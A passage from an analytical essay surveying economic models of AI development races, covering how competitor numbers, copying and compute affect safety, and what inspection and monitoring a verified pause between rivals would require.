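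Instead of sharing technology, the leader could pay the laggard to stop racing, but the laggard might not trust the payments to continue. Once the laggard stops, the gap grows until it can't catch up, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this keeps racing. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks the deal.

Stafford and Trager compare the deal to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first proposed a treaty that would only stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Countries without them objected, including several that could have built a bomb within a decade. The superpowers then added promises to share civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

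It is uncertain how much credit the treaty deserves. Alliances with nuclear powers also reduced the need for a bomb, and one historian cited by Stafford and Trager denies that the United States meant to trade civilian technology for restraint. Some studies find that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons.

Such a trade would be harder in AI if followers could copy what the leader offered. Neither a promise to share older discoveries nor a threat to stop sharing would have much influence on a developer that can reproduce each new model within months. Advanced chips, which followers can't copy, would give the leader more to bargain with. Evenly matched developers face a different problem, since neither would agree to stop and let the other win.

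Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory that would not require either side to give way. It would have an American and a Chinese chief executive, and the two governments would control it equally and split the tax revenue. Both countries would receive the laboratory's most powerful systems at the same time, so neither would have reason to attack before the other pulled ahead.

### Letting a rival catch up

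In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can restrain themselves without a treaty or a trade. Even then, the follower races at full speed until it catches up with the leader. Meanwhile, the leader slows down or stops if it is not too far ahead of safety knowledge. Once the firms are level, they wait for safety knowledge to catch up if it is behind, then advance together at the pace of that knowledge.

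A smaller gap shortens the wait and leaves the leader with less profit to give up. But if the danger is below the lower of the two limits described earlier, firms race even when they are level. A leader far beyond what safety knowledge can handle also carries on, because it would lose too much growth by waiting and still be exposed to the danger.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. Suppose each firm releases its models only after a delay of L, and its rival can't see them before then. A firm that holds back advances at speed g, the same speed as safety knowledge, while a racing firm advances at speed 1. If one firm starts racing, its rival doesn't notice until L has passed, and by then the racing firm has a lead of L(1 − g). The rival then races too, but only at the same speed, so it never closes the gap.

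The firms can tolerate a longer delay when the danger is greater. Suppose the danger is constant whenever capability exceeds safety knowledge, with the values from the earlier illustration (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, and a discount rate of 3). Time is measured in units of how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. Under the condition derived by Fudenberg and Koh, any delay is too long for restraint to survive if the danger is 0.5. The longest delay it can survive is 0.09 if the danger is 0.6 and 0.61 if the danger is 0.9. Once the danger reaches 1, there is no limit.

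These limits assume that nobody copies. If the rival could copy the hidden advance once it came out, the cheat's lead would shrink and it would gain less from cheating. The firms could then tolerate a longer delay. Copying would help less if the cheat kept its best models inside the company.

### Why a truce must also hold

The footrace compares an open race with a truce that both runners respect. A country could also sign a truce and then race in secret. Suppose two level rivals sign, and one gains a hidden head start that multiplies its odds by k before the other responds. Its chance of winning rises from 1/2 to k/(1 + k). By the rule for accepting a truce, cheating pays if that chance exceeds L/(W + L), which simplifies to

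k > L/W.

If losing is twice as bad as winning is good, this temptation doesn't threaten the truce unless one side can secretly double its odds. Doubling its odds would take a head start of just over nine months at Gan's contest sensitivity of 0.075 per month, or less than two months if a head start mattered five times as much. Halving the contest sensitivity doubles the head start a cheat needs, so diffusion could lengthen the response window even if inspectors were no faster.

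Parity also makes the truce more robust. Each of two equal rivals would have to double its odds of winning before cheating became worthwhile, while a country that began with a 60 percent chance would need to improve its odds by only a third. Equal rivals can therefore tolerate larger undetected violations than unequal ones, but they still need to be able to discover a violation and respond before it gives the cheat too great an advantage.

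Suspicion can ruin the agreement even when neither side would gain by cheating on an honest partner. Suppose the gain from winning, W, is 1, the loss from losing, L, is 2, and a secret head start multiplies a side's odds of winning by 1.5. An open race between equals is then worth −0.5 to each side, and an agreement that both keep is worth 0. Cheating on an honest partner is worth −0.2, so neither side wants to cheat if it trusts the other. But an honest side whose partner cheats gets −0.8, which is worse than an open race. This is a stag hunt. Each side should comply only if it is more than 60 percent sure that the other will, and being evenly matched doesn't give it that confidence.

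Goldstein and Salib recognize that their case depends on cooperation being "a live possibility," and they expect each country to worry that the other is racing in secret. They think a joint laboratory would make this worry easier to manage. The most powerful systems would probably need large facilities that are hard to hide, and inspectors would only have to confirm that no other laboratory had better models. But the joint laboratory would then have to stay ahead of every company in both countries, or the governments would have to hold those companies back. The joint laboratory would also give each side's researchers the knowledge to start a rival project if the partnership ended.

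Goldstein and Salib cite New START as a precedent. Under this treaty, the United States and Russia limited their nuclear arsenals and let each other verify compliance. Verification broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine, although the two countries' deployed arsenals were still roughly equal.

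## Whether more competitors make each one more reckless

Diffusion can add competitors without narrowing the gaps between existing ones. If no agreement restrains them, a newcomer affects the others in two opposing ways. Each developer causes a smaller part of the total danger, so its caution may seem to matter less. But a small gain in speed is less likely to decide who wins, so each developer has less reason to cut corners. Economists reach different conclusions about which effect is stronger, largely because their models differ on how much danger a newcomer adds.

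### When only the winner's precautions matter

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Safety levels and payoffs work as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' race between two states, so a team's safety level, s, is also the chance that its AI works if it wins. The enmity between teams, e, replaces η. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and the team with the highest capability minus safety always wins. The larger μ is, the more capability decides the race and the harder it is for a weak team to win by lowering its safety level.

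Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that gives up a little safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning instead of losing is worth es to it, so it gains εes/μ. The drawback is that it may win with a less safe system. Since it wins only one time in n, that costs it just ε/n. The two balance when

s = μ/(en),

up to a maximum of 1. Below that maximum, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level. A team's carelessness does harm only if that team wins, and in a crowded race it probably won't.

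Adding teams can instead make the race safer if each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Strong teams then rely on their capability, and only weak ones take large risks. An extra team leads every team to give up some safety, but it also makes a weak winner less likely. The second effect outweighs the first if capability matters enough.

If every team's capability is public, the danger depends only on the gap between the best two teams. A larger field is more dangerous because its two best teams are usually closer together. With n teams, the average gap is μ/(n + 1), which is a third of μ with two teams and a sixth with five. An extra team that ranks third or lower doesn't affect the danger.

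The chances of disaster below come from putting an enmity of 0.5 into the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 4 | Five teams, μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

AI developers are somewhere between the last two rows. They know their own models well and can test their rivals' released models, but not the unreleased ones.

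### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they devote more of that total to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe once it arrives.

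A much simpler example than theirs shows how this can happen. Suppose N firms share 100 units of resources equally. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the units put into speed, and each of those units adds one percentage point to the chance of disaster. Winning is worth 1 to a firm if there is no disaster, and a disaster costs every firm 1. Each firm adds speed until the better odds no longer make up for the extra danger. Together, the firms put (N − 1)/(2N) of the pool into speed.

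| Firms | Budget of each firm | Units each firm spends on speed | Share of the pool spent on speed | Expected payoff of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 12.5 | 25% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 11.1 | 33% | −0.11 |
| 5 | 20 | 8 | 40% | −0.28 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.5 | 45% | −0.40 |

As the number of firms grows, each one spends less on speed, but its budget shrinks faster, so a smaller share goes to safety. The chance of disaster equals the share of the firms' combined budget spent on speed, so it rises from 25 to 45 percent.

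The last column turns negative at three firms. All three would be better off if nobody built AGI, yet none gains by quitting. If one quit and the others changed nothing, the chance of disaster would fall from 33 to 22 percent. But the firm that quit could no longer win anything, so its expected loss would double from 0.11 to 0.22. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical market size at which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative. In larger markets, firms race even though they expect to lose. In an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

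*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies this reasoning to an extreme case. In its model, players choose when to deploy a dangerous AI system. A catastrophe would hurt a player equally whether that player or a rival had deployed first, so the risk doesn't affect the choice between going first and letting a rival do so. Making the catastrophe worse therefore deters nobody. This result depends on the choice being about who goes first. A firm that decides how much danger to add, as in the example above, still has some reason to hold back.

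The critical market size also affects what governments should do. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they use some of the extra resources for safety, but above the critical size it makes a catastrophe more likely. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. However, UChicago Harris reports that adding a public project that put safety before speed could lead private firms to be more cautious too.

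### Why two competitors might be the worst case

Polborn (2025) had reached almost the opposite conclusion a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In that paper's model, each of N developers chooses how loosely to restrict its technology, and looser restrictions make the technology more powerful. If a developer's looseness is x, its chance of winning is x^α divided by the sum of x^α for all the developers, so α measures how much extra power helps a developer win. But beyond some level of looseness, which nobody knows in advance, the technology causes a catastrophe for everyone. Winning is worth π, a catastrophe is worth −1, and surviving without the prize is worth 0.

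The danger depends only on the loosest developer. Any developer with stricter rules than that one is hurting its own odds without making anybody safer, so it relaxes its rules until they match. All the developers therefore end up equally loose. They can stop at a given level only if

α × (N − 1)π / (N(N + π)) ≤ ε,

where ε is the percentage fall in the chance of avoiding a catastrophe when a developer loosens its restrictions by 1 percent. The fraction on the left, which can be called the pressure term, measures how strongly competition pushes each developer toward looser rules.

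Polborn illustrates this by setting π to 0.1, which makes a catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good, and by assuming that risk rises in proportion to x. The formula gives these results for Polborn's two values of α.

| Developers | Pressure term | Chance of catastrophe if α = 3 | Chance of catastrophe if α = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0238 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.0215 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 0.0157 | 4.5% | 32% |
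| 10 | 0.0089 | 2.6% | 21% |

In both cases, the danger is greatest with two developers. When a developer has more rivals, loosening its rules slightly is less likely to win it the race. But it still risks its own destruction, which is just as bad for it no matter how many others die too.

This result holds only if the prize is small compared with the catastrophe. If π is above 1, two is no longer the worst number of developers. With a π of 3, the pressure term is 0.30 for two developers, 0.33 for three, 0.32 for four and 0.30 for five. Polborn considers a π above 1 implausible, because it means accepting a coin toss between the prize and a catastrophe. That seems right for human extinction, but it is less obvious for a company weighing bankruptcy against dominating a huge market.

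A larger field may also include someone more reckless. In Polborn's model, the developer that most wants to win sets the level for everyone. If two developers each have a π of 0.1 and a third joins with a π of just over 0.11, the benefit of the larger number disappears. In a field of ten, one developer with a π of about 0.27 is enough to cancel the benefit. Diffusion doesn't select newcomers for their caution, so how reckless an entrant is could easily matter more than the increase in the number of developers.

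Polborn also compares only the safest stable outcome for each number of developers. An outcome in which they all abandon restraint completely is always stable too, because no single developer can then reduce the danger by being careful. Polborn cites an argument that players would settle on the best outcome. That seems easier for two developers that know each other well than for ten.

### How much danger a newcomer adds

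Gan's takeoff model can produce either pattern. In the main case, the laboratories divide a fixed total danger, so adding a fourth reduces the danger from each of the other three, and each counts only a quarter of the harm its speed could do instead of a third. Each therefore has a higher racing hurdle, meaning that it requires a larger fall in hazard before it accepts another month of delay. With two laboratories, they put 11 percent of their computing power into research. This rises to 50 percent with three and to the limit of 95 percent with four, so a fifth makes no further difference.

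Gan also tries fixing the danger from each laboratory's own work, so that every newcomer adds to the total. Each laboratory then counts the same part of its own danger however many rivals it has. The part of the hurdle that comes from the contest becomes

3κ × (N − 1)π / (N(N + π)),

where κ is the contest sensitivity and π now stands for the prize divided by the value of a laboratory's own company. This contains exactly Polborn's pressure term. With Gan's π of 3, the pressure peaks at three laboratories.

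The table compares the two versions. Gan reports that the overall risk rises in both. The hurdles in the second version come from Gan's formula, and the risks for two, four and five laboratories are rough interpolations between Gan's other results.

| Laboratories | Hurdle, total danger fixed | Risk of catastrophe, total danger fixed | Hurdle, each laboratory's danger fixed | Risk of catastrophe, each laboratory's danger fixed |
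|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 53% | 7.5% | 56% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 75% | 8.3% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 81% | 8.0% | 83% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 81% | 7.5% | 87% |

When each laboratory's danger is fixed, each one is slightly more cautious when there are four or five than when there are three, but the world is less safe because more laboratories could cause a catastrophe. In the simpler example with a fixed pool of resources, each firm also spends less on speed when there are more firms, but their total spending on speed rises.

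The models therefore differ in their assumptions about how much of the harm from its own carelessness a developer takes into account, and how much it gains from extra speed. In Armstrong and colleagues' model without information, and in Gan's main case, the share of harm a developer takes into account shrinks as the number of developers grows, so each becomes more reckless. In Polborn's model, that share stays the same while the reward for extra speed shrinks.

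The other assumption is about how the dangers from different developers combine. In Polborn's model, all developers face the same unknown threshold, so if one is safe at a given level, the rest are too, and a newcomer at that level adds no danger. Gan adds the dangers together, as if each laboratory could fail in its own way.

AI developers probably fall between these cases. Two models trained on the outputs of a third may well share its flaws, and if the methods that everyone uses are safe, another laboratory using them adds little risk. But each laboratory also adds risks of its own, because it has its own security and managers and can make its own mistakes. For these risks, Gan's version with a fixed danger per laboratory seems the most realistic, at least if the newcomer brings its own chips. If chips are scarce and the newcomer has to take some from existing laboratories, the model of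 Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues fits better.

Greater similarity between developers may not be reassuring. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms are more likely to deploy AI too early when their technologies are more alike. They also describe an opposing effect, in which firms delay entering the market to learn from their rivals' experiments.

### What happens in a game with more players

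Experiments have not yet settled this question. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, people played a race game in pairs. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave language models a version with three, four or five players. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16 percent of the time in groups of three, 27 percent in groups of four and 22 percent in groups of five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model became steadily more reckless as the group grew.

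These figures come from only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk level. The payoffs also changed with the number of players. When everyone developed safely, each player earned 0.33 units a round in a group of three, earned nothing in a group of four, and lost 0.2 units in a group of five. A player might therefore abandon safe development in a larger group because it earned less, whatever the player thought of its rivals. Pham and colleagues conclude that they cannot isolate the effect of group size.

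It is also uncertain how well language models understand such games. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. As in the human experiment, the players in the game face no shared danger.

The models' instructions mattered far more than the number of players. When Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, GPT-5-nano's rate of unsafe choices rose by about 50 percentage points and GPT-5.4-nano's by 98. This result is weak evidence about real companies, but it fits Polborn's point that who is racing can matter more than how many are racing.

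### Lower stakes against more competitors

Diffusion may weaken the contest and add competitors at the same time. Gan does not compare the two effects, but the formula for the racing hurdle makes it possible. With Gan's prize of three times the value of a laboratory's company, the hurdle in the main case is

Nr + κ(N − 1) × 3/(3 + N),

where r is again the monthly discount rate. The table below shows what happens to the hurdle as laboratories join. The last column gives the cut in κ that would keep the hurdle at its original level.

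| Laboratories | Hurdle with the original κ | Hurdle with κ halved | Cut in κ that would offset entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.3% | 4.5% | None |
| 4 | 10.6% | 5.8% | 25% |
| 6 | 14.0% | 7.8% | 46% |
| 7 | 15.3% | 8.5% | 52% |
| 10 | 18.1% | 10.3% | 63% |

If diffusion halved the contest sensitivity κ, each laboratory would still race less hard than before with six competitors, but not with seven. Amodei counts four to six developers at or near the frontier, just within that limit. If κ fell by only 25 percent, a single newcomer would cancel the effect.

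The break-even number also depends on how diffusion lowers the stakes. If diffusion leaves κ unchanged and shrinks the prize from three times the value of a laboratory's company to that value, the hurdle with three laboratories is again 4.5 percent. It then takes nine laboratories rather than seven to bring the hurdle back to 8.3 percent, because a small prize matters even less when many laboratories compete for it.

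New entrants cancel the gain sooner if AI is less dangerous than Gan's main case assumes. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, the hurdle starts at only 1.7 percent a month, and the contest accounts for little more than half of it, so halving κ removes less of the hurdle. With κ halved, four laboratories would still race slightly less hard than the original three, but five would race harder.

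All these figures assume that the total danger is fixed and is divided among more laboratories as newcomers enter. If each laboratory instead adds its own danger, entry beyond three never raises the hurdle, and each laboratory becomes a little more cautious as others join, but the total danger still grows. With κ halved, the chance of catastrophe is 49 percent with three laboratories and back to about 75 percent with nine, by interpolation between Gan's results.

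## What verification costs when rivals are alike or numerous

A binding limit on development could remove more of the danger than any of these shifts in incentives. But each party will hold back only if it can tell whether the others are doing the same. How difficult this is depends on how fast a cheater could get ahead and how many places and parties must be watched.

### What inspectors would have to check

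Most proposals rely on controlling chips, because chips are physical and a frontier model needs a great many of them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the work into three tasks: stopping forbidden work on known chips, tracking newly made chips, and finding undeclared chips. They expect the first two to remain manageable. If inspectors cannot tell how the chips in a monitored building are being used, the operator can cut the building's power. New chips depend on a few suppliers. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make all the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the necessary lithography machines.

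Checking what known chips do is harder than counting them. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists claims an operator might have to prove, for example that its chips are only running a finished model or that a training run uses agreed code and data. Inspectors could, for example, rerun some of the declared work and see whether the results match. Amodo, which builds verification hardware, is piloting this method on a single rack of chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat such checks. Both projects are far smaller than a frontier data center.

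For now, the parties would have to rely mainly on human inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable today but says it is labor-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, expects that until remote monitoring matures, either inspectors would have to stay on site permanently or the chips would have to be off. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), a joint study by Chinese and Western researchers, Shih, Song and colleagues conclude that the available methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

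Safety work is even harder to verify. An inspector could measure how much computing power a laboratory gives to safety research, but could not easily tell whether the research made its models safe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with nuclear inspections, which rely on physical measurements that trained experts can independently confirm. No comparable test can detect in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, does not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

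The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, rejects the whole approach (NIPP, 2026). It argues that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability and countries compete over industrial inputs such as chips, factories, talent and energy. The objection is convincing for talent and safety work, but less convincing for chips, because inspectors can count them.

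### How cheaper training widens the search

Undeclared chips are the weak point in verification. Epoch AI has located data centers holding about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest but would still miss about a million.

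Whether anyone could find those chips depends on how many are in one place. The table uses the H100, an Nvidia chip, as the unit.

| Size of site (H100 equivalents) | Power use | What could give it away |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large water-cooling plant, unusual on a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Almost nothing, since it fits in a 12-meter container |

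In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level. Nobody was trying to hide these sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that deliberate concealment could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

As training gets cheaper, inspectors have to check smaller data centers. If costs keep halving every eight months, as Goldstein and Salib estimate, a training run that needs 100,000 H100s today would need 10,000 in about 27 months and 1,000 in about four and a half years. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could therefore have between 8 and 90 times as many sites to check, even if no new developer appeared.

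A cheat can skip most of the work by starting from an open-weight model. The draft treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of an existing model above 10²³. It would also require monitoring of groups of chips as small as 16 H100s. Training limits would still miss some progress because, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, a model can gain new abilities by computing for longer before it answers, without any new training run for inspectors to detect. This is one reason to think the draft treaty's commentary is right that monitoring will get harder the longer capabilities advance before an agreement.

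### Why inspections can endanger the party inspected

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom limit their weapons because the access that exposes cheating also exposes weaknesses that the other side could use in a war. Fear of cheating cannot explain this, in their view, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. For a deal to work, inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

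Their model shows how the first requirement depends on the weapon. In each period, a secret program succeeds with probability λ. If it has not succeeded, inspectors detect it with probability τ. Let S be the total benefit the deal creates and G what the cheat gains from success compared with being punished. Leaving out discounting and the cost of the program, inspections can deter cheating if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG.

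The left-hand side is what the cheater stands to lose, because the deal ends if inspectors find the program or if its success reveals it. If G is five times S and λ is 10 percent, inspectors must have at least a 44 percent chance of detecting the program in each period. If λ is 15 percent, they need at least a 71 percent chance. A rival that can build what the deal forbids more quickly must therefore accept closer inspection, which brings the deal closer to violating the second requirement.

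Iraq's weapons programs show what happens when no level of inspection can both verify compliance and keep the inspected state secure. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. They needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the security office that had concealed the programs. But Saddam lived in the palaces and the same office protected him, while the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Saddam kept the inspectors out, and American officials took that as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

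Better-designed inspections can ease the conflict. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed letting American and Soviet inspectors search for banned missiles anywhere at any time, then realized it could not accept such searches itself. The 1987 treaty instead gave inspectors access to a single production plant, where a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles.

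Daley applies the argument to AI. The same data center may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. An inspector who checks its chips, network traffic and workloads could also learn how quickly the country can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organizes its research. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines this problem for technologies with both civilian and military uses. Daley cites its contrast between missile silos, which satellites can easily recognize, and fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large AI data center is almost as easy to see as a silo, but it has many possible uses, as a fermenter does.

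Better tools for analyzing the data make it easier to spot a forbidden training run, but they also make it easier to work out a laboratory's plans from records that looked harmless when it handed them over, so they do not necessarily help. Daley wants systems that would let the inspected party confirm what inspectors collected and kept. No one yet knows whether such systems would work against a hostile state.

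Diffusion may reduce part of this problem, because inspectors can give away fewer of a laboratory's methods to a rival that already knows most of them. But diffusion does not make it safer to reveal which data centers the armed forces depend on, or how to attack them.

### What it takes to deter a secret advance

*Agreements Have a Clock* leaves these security costs aside and examines whether two countries would pay for enough monitoring to keep a pause going. Both continue their safety research during the pause, but either could secretly resume work on stronger models.

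In the main example, survival is worth 1 to a country and full strategic control is worth another 4. The two countries share control equally unless one advances and the other does not respond. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
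|---|---|---|
| It advances and its rival keeps pausing | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It keeps pausing while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race and get 1.0. If monitoring reveals the secret program in time, the honest country restarts its own, and both still get 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because the honest country would get only 0.6 if it kept waiting.

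"In time" means within the response window, w, measured in months. If inspectors would discover a secret program at an average rate of m per month, they miss it throughout the window with probability e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay if

e^(−mw) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5.

This holds when inspectors have at least a 32 percent chance of catching the cheat, which requires m to be at least 0.383/w. With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032, which means inspectors must take no more than about 31 months on average to find a secret program.

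Each country must also prefer a monitored pause to racing. In the example, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.056. A country will therefore both join and comply only if the window is at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months. With a shorter window, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by more than the pause raises it.

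Gan's payoffs and monitoring cost are illustrative. Under these assumptions, a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would go undetected 68 percent of the time. To catch 90 percent of cheats within a 12-month window, each country would have to pay about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause. Coe and Vaynman, however, consider inspection budgets negligible in most cases compared with the cost of an arms race. If that is also true of AI, countries are more likely to reject monitoring because of what it reveals than because of its price.

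### Why the response window shrinks

The baseline follower is six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from copying. It needs 12 months to catch up with a paused leader, which is long enough for an agreement to start. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a secret program that starts later has more computing power and catches up faster. A program that starts after one year of pausing needs 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. The agreement stops being worthwhile when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause, even though the gap between the two countries' models has not changed.

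A slow response shortens the time the agreement can last. The agreement lasts only until month 14.8 if the leader needs a month to restart its program, and until month 10.9 if it needs two. It also lasts only until month 10.9 if computing power doubles every three months instead of every six. A limit on new chips could therefore make a pause last longer, even if it didn't help inspectors.

These dates assume that the leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower catches up, which optimists about diffusion would dispute. Suppose the follower cheats from the beginning and the leader does not respond during the planned 36-month pause. The follower overtakes the leader's frozen models, but it has nothing left to copy, and its own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace. When the leader restarts on schedule, it still finishes the takeoff first. Cheating therefore helps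 this follower only if a temporary lead is useful before either side finishes.

### Copying and computing power pull in opposite directions

Two followers with the same lag can leave a leader very different amounts of time to respond. In the first four rows below, the follower is six months behind and starts at the same speed, but the share of its progress that comes from copying varies. In the last row, it copies nothing and has as much computing power as the leader.

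| Initial progress from copying | Time to catch a paused leader | Agreement can last until |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 months | Month 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 months | Month 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 months | Month 2.5 |
| None | 6.0 months | Never starts |
| None, equal computing power | 4.4 months | Never starts |

Copying slows as the gap closes, but a follower's own research gets faster as it installs more chips. Deterring a follower with equal computing power takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as the baseline. That much monitoring would cost each country about 2.3, more than the 1.5 it gains from the pause, so no agreement can start.

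Spillover and convergence therefore have opposite effects on verification when the lag is the same. A follower that stays six months behind mainly by copying is easier to hold to a pause than one that does so through its own research. But if the follower's own research stays the same, faster copying shortens the window, which is why halving the copying rate lengthened the catch-up time in the earlier estimate.

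A larger advantage in computing power can make up for a shorter lead. If the follower copies nothing, an agreement can start only when the leader is at least 11.6 months ahead with equal computing power, 7.3 months ahead if the follower has half as much, and 4.9 months ahead if it has a quarter. With Parrack's nine-to-one ratio of American to Chinese computing power, the same formula gives a required lead of about three months, close to the current American lead. Copying would raise the required lead. Even so, America's stock of chips may do more than its research lead to make a pause with China enforceable, and convergence in computing power would remove that advantage.

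### When equals can keep a pause

If two countries are level in both models and computing power, any secret progress puts the cheat ahead at once. No amount of monitoring is enough if merely being ahead is decisive. But if a cheat needs a lead of some length to win, its rival can still respond until the lead reaches that length. Let D be the decisive lead, measured in months of full-speed progress from the start of the takeoff. After the countries have paused for d months, the response window is

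12 × log₂[1 + (2^(D/12) − 1) × 2^(−d/12)] months.

It equals D when the pause begins, then shrinks as the two countries install more chips.

| Lead needed to be decisive | Window after a year of pausing | Agreement can last until |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.3 months | Never starts |
| 9 months | 5.1 months | Month 5.7 |
| 12 months | 7.0 months | Month 12.4 |
| 18 months | 11.2 months | Month 22.8 |

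This is the most encouraging of Gan's results for those who think diffusion helps cooperation. The whole takeoff lasts eighteen months, so in the last row a cheat gains nothing unless it completes the takeoff. Equally matched rivals can then sustain a pause longer than the baseline leader and follower, whose agreement ends at month 18.9. But if a six-month lead is decisive, equals cannot start a pause. Governments that disagree about how long a lead has to be to be decisive will therefore disagree about whether a pause between equals is enforceable.

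The agreement also lasts longer when the countries have equal prospects in an open race. The baseline assumes that each would win half of the strategic control, although one of them is ahead. If the leader expected to win 55 percent, the agreement would end at month 10.8 instead of 18.9, and at 60 percent, at month 2.9. The follower would have less to lose by provoking a race, so deterring it would take more monitoring. Convergence in computing power would probably make the countries' prospects more equal, but it would also shorten the time to respond. Gan treats these two changes separately, so it is unclear from the model which would matter more.

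### Cheaper monitoring and shared safety research

Halving the cost of monitoring halves the window an agreement needs, to 3.45 months. In the baseline, cooperation then lasts until month 31.8, when too little of the 36-month pause is left for a cheater to catch up. Doubling the cost prevents an agreement from starting.

When rivals are nearly equal, cheaper monitoring can determine whether they reach an agreement. Halving the cost makes a pause possible with a follower that has equal computing power and is six months behind, although Gan's formula implies that the pause would last only about five months. If the rivals were completely equal and a six-month lead would be decisive, it would last about eleven months. Progress on tools like Amodo's therefore matters more if diffusion brings rivals closer together.

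The parties could also agree that the follower will do as much safety research as the leader. In the baseline, the follower learns only half as fast. Equal effort lowers the chance of catastrophe with a 36-month pause from 2.3 to 1.6 percent in the physical part of the model. If the 10 percent risk in the payoff table falls by the same proportion, the pause is worth 2.6 instead of 2.5. Each country then has more to lose by cheating and is willing to pay more for monitoring, so the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

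That gain disappears if checking the safety research makes monitoring more than 27 percent more expensive. Gan suggests that the extra cost could be small if the same inspections also covered it. But inspectors are worst equipped to check this kind of work, and a country could train stronger models and call it safety research.

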